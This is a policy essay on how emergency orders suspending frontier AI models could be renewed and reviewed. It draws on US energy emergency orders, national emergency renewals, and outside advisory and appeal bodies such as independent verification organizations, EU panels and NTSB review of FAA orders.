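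Subsection (f) does not require the Secretary to explain what has changed since the last finding, or why the developer has not yet met the criteria for rescission. It also leaves open whether a renewal can set new criteria. If so, a developer that had nearly finished one repair could have to make a different one.

### Seven orders for one power plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 is a good test of 90-day renewals. It lets the US Energy Secretary order power plants to run during a war or in an emergency such as a sudden shortage of electricity. Congress added a time limit in 2015 through *H. R. 22*. An order that may conflict with environmental law now expires within 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time as necessary to meet the emergency. Neither this law nor Section 8 limits the number of renewals, but only Section 8 expressly requires a new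 finding on current facts.

The Energy Department issued 21 orders under Section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. It has issued 61 in the last two years, by the journal's count. Many of the recent orders have kept old power plants open past their planned closing dates.

J.H. Campbell, in West Olive, Michigan, is a 64-year-old coal plant that its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close on May 31, 2025. Michigan's utility regulator and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the grid across 15 states, had approved the plan. On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) notes that MISO had not asked for the order. Wright has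 since renewed the order six times.

| Order | Issued | Runs until | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 | Tight power reserves in summer 2025 |
| 2 | August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | The same |
| 3 | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | The summer reasons, winter risks, and shortages forecast from 2027 |
| 4 | February 17, 2026 | May 18, 2026 | Year-round risks |
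| 5 | May 18, 2026 | August 16, 2026 | Continuing near-term and long-term risks |
| 6 | August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 | The same, with newer forecasts and a January storm |
| 7 | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 | The original conditions, and a federal report on the previous winter |

If the latest order runs its full course, a power limited to 90 days will have kept the plant open for 630.

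The May 2025 order relied on a forecast that the region's worst shortfall would probably come in August. In November, after that month had passed, Wright repeated the summer reasons in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-9* (2025) and added others, including the electricity demand of AI data centres. He cited a survey that projected a possible capacity surplus in 2026 and deficits from 2027 onward, long after the November order would expire. He also cited assessments of the two previous winters, because the one for the coming winter was not out yet.

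The department later changed its account of the earlier orders too. In November 2025 it described the original concern as tight reserves "during the summer 2025 period". The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), issued in August 2026, attributes all five earlier orders to year-round concerns. It lists the results of an April 2026 capacity auction among the facts behind those orders, although Wright had signed four of the five by then. Readers can detect these discrepancies only because the department publishes its orders.

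The renewals contained some new evidence. A storm in January 2026 strained the grid badly enough for MISO to declare an energy emergency alert, and the August order cites it. The order also discloses that the most recent winter assessment rated the region at normal risk for 2026, which did not help the department's case. But the department reached the same conclusion whether or not the evidence supported it. The plant generated about 509,000 megawatt-hours a month in the summer of 2025 and about 286,000 a month from January to May 2026, yet the department called its capacity "vital" both times. Some of that drop may be seasonal, but a reviewer looking for reasons to let the order lapse would have wanted to discuss it.

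The 2015 law also requires the department to consult an environmental agency before each renewal and to publish any conditions the agency proposes. The agency proposed no conditions for the August 2026 order.

### What the renewals cost

Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the Campbell coal plant open until June 30, 2026 at $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in revenue (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*, 2026). That is about $640,000 a day. Michigan's attorney general gave a figure of $295 million in September (Michigan Public, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*, 2026). By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026). It hopes to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other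 states (Grist, *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*).

Wright says that keeping coal plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026). In CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*, environmental groups say there is no evidence the plant ever prevented an outage. The January alert makes it plausible that the extra capacity was useful, but it does not show that Campbell prevented a blackout. Either way, the renewals cost the department very little. An emergency order over an AI model would likewise leave the developer and its customers to bear the losses while the Secretary decided whether to continue it.

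### The court ruling on the first order

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, decided on September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit set aside the May 2025 order. The judges read "emergency" as a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department in particular, because the states cannot or will not deal with it. The department had shown only that a shortfall was possible. As the National Law Review explains, the department had given no specifics about the likely size, date, place or probability of a shortfall, and the forecast it relied on also found that MISO had adequate resources for expected peaks. When opponents asked it to reconsider, the department also argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, which the judges thought was even further from an emergency.

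The Department of Energy's own regulations defined an emergency as an "unexpected" shortage of electricity, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). Consumers Energy had announced the early closure four years in advance.

Under the ruling, a distant harm can justify an emergency order. The judges' example was a deteriorating nuclear plant that risks a serious outage in three years unless somebody acts now. It would be sensible to read "impending" in the FRONTIER Act the same way. The Secretary would have to show why the government must act today, even if the disaster might be years away.

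By the time of the ruling, the May 2025 order had expired more than a year earlier and the August 2026 order was in force, so the plant kept running. Wright renewed it again in November. CBS News describes this as defying the court, though formally the judges had set aside only the expired order. Their reasoning is still a serious problem for the later orders, which rely even more on long-term forecasts. On December 4 the court refused to reconsider its decision (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

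Requiring a finding on current facts, as Section 8 does, would have improved the Campbell orders but probably would not have ended them, because Wright could usually point to a new forecast or a recent storm. The main fault was his idea of what counts as an emergency, which no one else had to approve at each renewal.

### Yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act

Wright's orders also cite the national energy emergency that President Trump declared on January 20, 2025. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs such declarations, which make special powers available under many other laws. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary.

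Presidents rarely miss this deadline if they want an emergency to continue. President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades. The renewal notices are typically short and repeat that the threat continues. More than 40 emergencies are in force, and most of them support economic sanctions. Some of these sanctions may be good policy, but a policy that has outlasted several presidents belongs in ordinary law.

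The Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. With 40 emergencies, that would mean 80 reviews a year in each house. Congress has almost entirely ignored this duty. It held no vote on ending an emergency until 2019, and the votes since then took place because members objected to a particular declaration, not because a six-month review was due. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency with a resolution that President Biden signed. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the energy emergency by 52 votes to 47.

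In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), a federal appeals court held that an emergency continues even if Congress has not met to review it. Emergencies also became harder to end in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel executive action without giving the President a chance to veto the cancellation. Since then, opponents have in practice needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency that the President wants to keep.

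Presidents renew emergencies because the emergencies would otherwise end. Congress has no comparable reason to conduct its reviews, which suggests that an order should also end if its reviewer does not act. Yet even with a deadline, presidential renewal has mostly been a formality, since the president who renews an emergency is also the one using its powers.

### Ways to make renewal harder

Congress could cap the number of renewals. A limit of two would have ended the Campbell orders on February 17, 2026. Officials could try to evade the cap by calling a renewal a new order, so the test for "materially different" facts would have to exclude an updated forecast of the same danger.

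The serious objection to a cap is that a real danger may outlast it. A model that reliably helps people make a pathogen is as dangerous on day 316 as on day 1 if nobody has found a repair. Once the order lapsed, the developer might publish the model's weights, and no later order could recall every copy. The Energy Department makes a similar argument for Campbell, because a coal plant is hard to restart once its owner has begun to dismantle it. A cap would be especially risky in the FRONTIER Act, which makes Section 8 the only federal power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. After the renewals ran out, the government would need a new law or materially different facts. If Congress wants a cap, it should also provide a slower, more lasting procedure that takes over when the emergency power ends, much as the Clean Air Act sends the Environmental Protection Agency to court.

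Another remedy is to raise the standard of proof with each renewal. The Secretary might need only adequate evidence at first, then have to show that the danger is more likely than not, and eventually produce clear and convincing evidence. This makes sense because a department that has had nine months to test a model should know more than it did on the first night. But some dangers stay uncertain even after long study. If careful tests still left a 30% chance that a model would help someone kill thousands of people, a "more likely than not" rule would require the Secretary to release it.

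Requiring more thorough work at successive renewals would be better than requiring a higher probability of harm. Every renewal could require the Secretary to state how severe the harm might be, how likely it is, and what has changed since the last finding. From the second onward, renewals could also require an outside team to repeat the tests and the Secretary to explain why a narrower restriction would not be enough. An official could meet these requirements honestly and still keep a dangerous model offline.

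Congress could also require someone other than the official who issued an order to approve its renewal. The 2015 law that limited Section 202(c) orders also created an emergency power over attacks on the electricity grid. Orders under that power last only 15 days, and for each further period the President must state in writing that the emergency or the need for the measure continues. Keeping an order in force for 90 days would take six presidential directives. That is a real burden, but it would not have stopped the Campbell orders, because Wright was carrying out the President's own energy policy.

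Approval by the legislature is more independent. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. France already requires its parliament to approve any state of emergency that lasts more than 12 days. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, until November 2017, and then moved several of the powers into permanent law. Legislators can therefore become as reluctant as ministers to take responsibility for lifting a restriction. The US Congress could also do the opposite and let an order against a dangerous model lapse because of an unrelated scheduling dispute.

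A judge is probably the best choice to approve renewals when an order covers a single company's model, because a judge has to rule on an application and can hear the developer's evidence. The Secretary could renew the order once alone but would need a court's approval for each further period. To prevent a dangerous model from being released because the court is busy, the order could continue for 14 days after the Secretary applied, or longer if the judge needed more time. With these checks, the number of renewals could remain unlimited, so a danger that lasted three years could justify an equally long suspension.

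## Outside advisory bodies

A judge who had to approve a renewal would hear different accounts of the evidence from the Commerce Department and the developer, and would rarely have the technical training to choose between them. Outside experts could examine the model and publish an opinion. If they could only make recommendations, they would have to persuade someone with the power to lift or narrow the order.

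Officials often follow advice that does not bind them. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote on difficult questions about drugs and medical devices, but it can decide against their advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) compared the panels' votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later actions and found that the agency disagreed with about 22% of the votes. Much of the agreement probably came from both groups looking at the same data, but an agency that publicly overrules its own experts is also expected to explain why.

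A published opinion that the evidence for an AI order is weak would help the developer in court, where judges ask whether an agency dealt with serious objections. Legislators and journalists could quote the opinion as coming from someone the developer does not pay. It might also help a Secretary who wants to lift a restriction, because a Secretary who follows expert advice can share the blame if something goes wrong.

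### What gives advice its force

Congress can give an advisory body considerable influence without letting it issue orders. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at nuclear weapons plants. The board chooses what to examine, employs its own engineers, has access to classified material, and can subpoena witnesses and documents. It publishes its recommendations, except for classified parts, and the Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject each one in a public reply. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can repeat it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the President decides whether to accept its advice.

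An agency can easily disregard a board that lacks these powers. If only the agency can request a review, it won't request one when its case is weak. If the experts have not seen the secret evidence, the Secretary can answer any criticism by claiming that the evidence would have changed their minds. A department that lends a board its staff can recall them during an awkward inquiry. A Secretary who does not have to reply to the board can wait for the press to lose interest.

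An AI board would need a tighter timetable than the nuclear one. For a provisional order served on March 1, the department could hand over its file by March 4, the board could publish its opinion by March 22, and the Secretary could reply by March 29. The order would lapse on April 15, so the opinion could still influence whether a final order followed. The board's eighteen days would be too short to study a model thoroughly, but long enough to repeat the tests in the file and check whether they support the department's conclusion.

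### Warnings before an order

The FRONTIER Act mainly uses outside experts to warn the government about developers. Under the July text from the U.S. House, developers must retain an independent verification organization (IVO) if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which probably covers a handful of firms. An IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refuses risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

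The IVO has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, starting when it determines that the risk exists. An assessor with worrying but inconclusive results could therefore keep testing for weeks without triggering the deadline. To make the determination, the IVO must conclude both that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and that it falls short of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its risks.

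If an IVO finds that a model could soon help someone attack a power grid, but believes the model's value to medicine outweighs the danger, the bill, read literally, would not require a referral. Yet Section 8 lets the Secretary act on the danger alone, and a public official should be the one to weigh a possible disaster against medical progress. Congress could fix this by requiring a referral whenever an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

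The bill also gives IVOs mixed incentives to report problems. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives it good reason to report early. But the bill's immunity from lawsuits covers losses connected with a catastrophic risk that materializes. If an IVO misses a danger and people die, their families can sue only for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO raises a false alarm and the Secretary shuts down a model, no catastrophe has materialized, so the immunity may not protect the IVO from a claim by the developer. Congress should protect referrals made in good faith from such claims.

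The bill does not require the Secretary to reply to a warning. Its closest substitute is that state attorneys general who opt in would receive copies of the referrals. They could not suspend a model under Section 8, but a Secretary who ignored a warning would know that other elected or appointed officials had read it.

The warnings would also take time to begin. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers have a year to retain an IVO after the first suitable one receives a licence. If both used all their time, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if licensing took longer.

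Industry groups object to the access that assessors need. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, said the auditing and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The bill lets developers impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules on an IVO, which should address most of this risk. For example, requiring assessors to examine files on the developer's premises would be inconvenient but workable. But an assessor that cannot see the unredacted files would have to take the developer's word for what they contain.

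In the European Union, a public panel is responsible for warning regulators. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the European Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model, or move towards restrictions under Article 93.

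The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider on its behalf. But Article 90, like the American bill, lets the regulator decide what to do with a warning and sets no deadline for a reply. An IVO would know much more about one company's internal workings. The European panel may have less information, but it can compare several companies' models and does not depend on any of them for income.

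### Advice as a condition of acting

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the European Commission an emergency power that it can use only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators. The power applies in a crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the Union or a significant part of it. The Commission can then require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it.

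The procedure works as follows:

1. The Commission, which chairs the board but has no vote, asks for a recommendation.
2. The board votes within 48 hours. Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough.
3. If the board recommends action, the Commission may adopt a decision, which it must publish. The measures can last up to three months.
4. The platform chooses the specific measures, and the Commission reports to the board on how they are working.
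5. The Commission needs another recommendation from the board to extend the period, by at most three months.

The drafters added the Article 36 power after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. An early version would have let the Commission declare a crisis on its own, and European Digital Rights and other civil liberties groups objected. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36, so nobody knows whether the board would ever refuse.

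The board only makes recommendations, but it can stop the Commission from acting by withholding one. Its members answer to 27 different governments, so no single politician can replace a majority of them. American proposals require much weaker consultation. Section 8 would have the Secretary consult a subordinate, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consult two other members of the administration. All of these advisers could lose their jobs for giving unwelcome advice.

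A 48-hour vote would be too slow for the first night of an AI emergency but manageable for a final order, because the provisional order would stay in force during the vote. Congress could let the Secretary act alone to suspend a model, then require an outside board's recommendation before the final order. The main risk is that the board might refuse to support an order against a dangerous model. The board's failure to vote in time should therefore not block the order.

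### No outside review after the order

Section 8 does not assign any outside expert body to review an emergency order after the Secretary issues it. The bill's expert panels advise only on granting and revoking IVO licences. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the IVO market, including whether the assessors are independent of the AI industry, but that report would not cover the Secretary's orders.

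Under one provision, the Under Secretary can require an extra IVO assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check repairs or monitor significant changes in risk. A willing Under Secretary could adapt this power after an order to get a second opinion on whether a new safeguard works. But the Under Secretary would decide whether to request it, and the IVO would be asked to assess the developer's safeguards, not whether the Secretary acted reasonably. Its opinion might still cast doubt on the order.

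Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, as Zvi describes it, randomly selected panels of three judges would decide permit applications within 60 days, using private technical evaluators. His account of the bill's emergency powers mentions no comparable panel. Jules Robins notes that the Center's model legislation would give one official inside the agency legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough. That official could push for an emergency order the head had failed to issue, but would have little reason to question an excessive one.

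The Center for AI Policy described its 2025 version as putting "a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems", but its announcements name no outside body to review emergency orders. The companies' proposals also focus on checking developers. According to Khan, the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint could not block a model's deployment, whereas the government could under Anthropic's proposal. A government with that power would also need someone to check its judgement.

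### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States recently had a board that investigated major cyber incidents after the event, much as accident investigators study a plane crash. President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to be created in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were about 15 senior officials and private security experts. The board had no power to compel evidence and relied on the department for staff.

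Its most effective report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to forge credentials and read email at 22 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a blog post in September 2023 giving a probable explanation for the key's theft, and later realised it lacked evidence for this. Microsoft corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

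That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The company had started a security programme before the report appeared, so the board does not deserve all the credit, but its findings made it much harder for Microsoft to defend a vague promise to improve.

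Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, but the board had no subpoena power, so a company or agency that refused could have left it with little evidence. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board a limited subpoena power. The board was also poorly placed to judge the government. A Homeland Security official chaired it, and it never produced a review of the SolarWinds breach, a Russian intrusion into several federal agencies, although Biden's order had made that review its first task. An AI board with the same structure would probably be better at criticising Anthropic or OpenAI than at criticising the Secretary who appointed it.

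On January 20, 2025, the first day of the new administration, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications networks. The board never finished the investigation and had not been re-formed by July 2026. No statute required the board to exist, so the department could stop its work with a short memo.

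### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a much stronger legal foundation. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007 to examine whether counterterrorism programmes adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats, the Senate confirms its members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members can read classified records and interview officials. They can also ask the Attorney General to subpoena documents from a private company. An Attorney General who refuses must explain why and inform Congress.

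The board must also list, in its regular reports to Congress, each proposal that it advised against and the government carried out anyway. A Secretary could still reject the advice, but Congress would find out. An AI board could easily copy this rule.

In January 2014, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis and should end. Officials had defended the programme as essential, a claim that hardly anyone outside the government could check. The board studied the classified success stories and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015.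 The board had supplied some of the best evidence for ending it, though another expert group had also recommended doing so and a federal appeals court had just found the programme unlawful.

The board made 22 recommendations in that report and in a second one on foreign surveillance. By early 2016 it reported that the government had carried out every one at least partly, or had taken significant steps towards doing so. It had less success in 2023, when three of its five members recommended that a court approve certain searches for Americans' communications and the other two opposed this. Legislators on either side could therefore quote a member who agreed with them. Congress renewed the surveillance law in April 2024 without that requirement, after a House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212 to 212 tie.

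In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, and the President dismissed them when they refused. Another seat was already vacant, so the board had only one member left and needs three for a quorum. Staff could continue some existing work, but the board could no longer adopt reports or start major reviews. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling in July.

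Vacancies had weakened the board before. It had no members for several years after Congress made it independent, and it lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. A president who dislikes a board can therefore quietly stop its work by not nominating anyone.

| | IVOs | EU scientific panel | EU Digital Services Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | Privacy board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts its work | Continuous assessment of a client | Its own suspicion about a model | A request from the Commission | Homeland Security Secretary or the President | Its own choice |
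| Access to secrets | The developer's | Through the Commission | What the Commission shares | Members with clearances | Classified government records |
| Power to compel evidence | Fines for developers that refuse access | Can ask the Commission to demand it | None | None | Over agencies; over companies through the Attorney General |
| Staff and money | The client pays | From the Commission | From the Commission | From the department | Its own |
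| Deadline | 72 hours to refer | None in Article 90 | 48 hours to vote | None in general | None in general |
| Publishes its advice | No; the developer publishes regular reports | Not required by Article 90 | The Commission publishes any decision | Yes, through the department | Yes, where unclassified |
| If the government disagrees | No duty to reply | No duty to reply | It cannot act without a recommendation | No duty to reply | The board tells Congress |

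### What the 2026 dismissal ruling changes

For 90 years Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without citing any of those reasons. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended that protection.

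Members of a new AI board inside the executive branch should therefore expect that a president can dismiss them at any time, whatever terms Congress gives them. Lawyers could argue that a purely advisory board falls outside the ruling because it exercises no executive power. The argument is respectable, but testing it in court would take months, and the privacy board's experience suggests that such a delay would be enough to ruin a review of a 45-day order.

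Congress can still decide by statute that a board exists, what it must examine and how much money it receives. A memo stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board, but could not so easily abolish a board created by statute. The privacy board also existed by statute, though, and a few dismissals left it unable to do most of its work. The law should therefore specify what happens when seats are empty. It could let any remaining members finish a review, and require the staff to publish a factual report if no members remain. Each report would have to list who voted, since a president could otherwise dismiss everyone except a loyal ally and let that person speak for the board.

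Putting the board in the legislative branch would be a more durable solution. Congressional leaders of both parties, not the President, already appoint the 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which studies security and trade and sends recommendations to Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A congressional board could therefore never lift an emergency order itself, but that limit matters little if the board only gives advice.

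Access to intelligence would be the main difficulty. A Secretary who readily shared it with a board inside the administration might refuse to share it with one that worked for Congress. Section 8 could require the Secretary to give the complete file to cleared board members in secure facilities, but a president might still claim a constitutional right to withhold some of it. I expect there would be a few such disputes, but people could learn something about the order even from a public refusal to produce the evidence.

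### Experts who have ties to the industry

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer, and many of the others work for a rival or for a firm that both companies pay. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable jailbreak, was one of Anthropic's largest investors and also built its own models. An Amazon engineer on a review board would have had reason to defend Anthropic as an investment and to criticise it as a competitor.

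The government also struggles to keep its own experts. Chris Fall, who directed the Commerce Department's testing centre and joined the June talks with Anthropic, left after three months in the job, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under the 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, senior staff of the proposed agency could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi worries about the revolving door between government and industry but thinks these restrictions may be too harsh. Applied to a review board in late 2026, the employment restriction would exclude any engineer who had worked at a frontier developer since late 2023. The remaining candidates might be independent but have no inside experience of building current models.

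A board could give votes only to members without financial ties and have engineers from the industry explain the technology and answer questions in recorded sessions. The Cyber Safety Review Board did something similar through recusal. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so Dmitri Alperovitch took her place for the Microsoft review. Recusal works less well on a small AI board, where one case might disqualify half the members. It would help to keep a larger roster and draw a few people from it for each order.

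IVOs have a more direct conflict because the developer chooses and pays them. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary. The bill forbids developers from tying payment for the separate annual audits under Section 4 to the results. Section 5 contains no such ban for IVOs, though the regulations could add one. Even with a fixed fee, an assessor has a reason to please the developer, which might hire someone else next year.

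How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

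Measuring smoke is much simpler than assessing a language model, and random assignment accomplishes little if only two or three IVOs exist. But the Under Secretary could still collect the fees, assign the assessors and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The bill would need an amendment, because it currently requires each developer to retain its own IVO.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

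If Congress or an agency sets up a board with outside members, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 usually applies unless the law provides otherwise. The act requires a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints, public notice of meetings and public access to most documents. A committee can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets. Its charter normally expires after two years unless the government renews it.

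The rules for federal advisory committees are sensible for a committee that meets four times a year, but they work badly in an emergency. Agencies normally announce meetings 15 days in advance, a third of the time a provisional order lasts, although they can give shorter notice in exceptional circumstances. More seriously, a federal employee must approve each meeting and its agenda, and can adjourn it. If that employee worked for the Commerce Department, the department under review could end an uncomfortable discussion.

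Congress exempted the privacy board by making it an agency, and Homeland Security used a special power to exempt the Cyber Safety Review Board. An AI board would probably need an exemption too, but its statute should keep the requirements for balanced membership and published documents. It should also require members to publish their financial interests, as members of the EU's scientific panel must. Under the general ethics rules, committee members who represent an industry do not face the same conflict restrictions as independent experts, so the statute should specify that every voting member serves as an independent expert.

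### A regulator with industry input

Bloomberg reported on July 17, 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry. Lau and colleagues explain that the idea was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. FINRA can write rules, fine firms and expel them, so an AI version could have much more than an advisory role.

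An advisory body funded by developers could pay salaries that a government department cannot match and hire experts who have recently built frontier models. It could also survive a hostile administration more easily if its members had private contracts instead of government appointments. But the developers would be paying for their own supervision, and established companies might write the tests that new ones must pass.

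An emergency order against one developer would worsen the conflict of interest, because competitors could gain customers while that developer's model was offline. Those competitors should have no vote on the case. The law also limits how far a private regulator can go. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator would probably face a similar challenge if it tried to shut down a model on its own authority. It would run less legal risk by testing the model and advising the Secretary, sending its report to the developer and the public docket at the same time.

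## Outside reviewers that can overturn an order or must report on it

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's licence with immediate effect, the pilot can ask a different agency to suspend the order, and that agency has five days to answer. Apart from the courts, no one outside the Commerce Department could suspend an emergency order under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Britain gives judges a similar power over urgent surveillance warrants, and Canada requires a public inquiry after every national emergency.

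### Aviation emergency orders

The FAA issues certificates to pilots, mechanics and airlines, and can suspend or revoke one immediately by emergency order if it believes safety requires it. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 3,742 of the cases the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997 had begun with an emergency order, or about 470 a year. Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is better known for investigating crashes. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and gave it the job of deciding appeals against the FAA. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

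Until 2000 the NTSB could decide whether a revocation was justified but could not question the FAA's claim that it was urgent. Congress changed this after the case of Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot. FAA inspectors watched him at an air show in 1992 and reported two months later that he seemed frail. The agency grounded him the following April, although the doctors who had examined him at its request had found him fit. Under the law that followed, an emergency case goes through two reviews:

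1. The FAA serves the order, and the holder must stop flying or operating at once.
2. The holder has two days to petition against the claim of an emergency. An NTSB judge must rule within five days of receiving the petition.
3. If the judge grants the petition, the order is on hold until the appeal ends. The losing side cannot take this ruling to the full board.
4. The holder can separately appeal against the revocation itself. A judge must complete that hearing within 30 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.
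5. Either side can then appeal to the five members, and the whole process must finish within 60 days.

AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, an article in an aviation magazine, found that 24 people had petitioned for the first review by October 2000 and none had succeeded. The judge rejected six petitions on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline or a missing copy of the order, and denied the other 18. If the FAA was still issuing orders at its 1990s rate, only about one in ten people who received an order had petitioned.

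The main reason was the test the NTSB had adopted. Its judges had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true and decide only whether, on those facts, letting the certificate holder keep flying would endanger safety. So even a pilot who could prove that the FAA had the wrong person would have lost at this stage.

The chief judge, William Fowler, also read "emergency" broadly. The FAA revoked the licence of a pilot named Esser about 17 months after he had allegedly flown passengers with an expired medical certificate, which he had since renewed. Fowler accepted that people usually use the word for matters needing immediate attention, but held that it also covers serious situations in which time matters less. In another case, a flight dispatcher named Baird sent the FAA certified records of her training and heard nothing for five months, until the agency issued an emergency suspension. Fowler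 called the agency's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. According to the article, he said it would be hard to think of any case in which he could suspend an emergency order.

At least one petition had succeeded by 2012. The FAA had revoked a pilot's certificates because he allegedly left a drug-testing site before finishing the test. He showed that he had paid for and passed another test at the same site within about three hours. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes the case and proposed letting every petitioner submit such evidence on whether the danger was urgent. The NTSB adopted that change later that year but kept the assumption that the FAA's allegations are true. Nobody seems to have published a full count of petitions since 2000, so the long-run success rate is unknown. However, one supporter of the old rules, responding to the NTSB's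 December 2010 request for comments, wrote that the board had upheld the FAA's emergency claims in the vast majority of cases.

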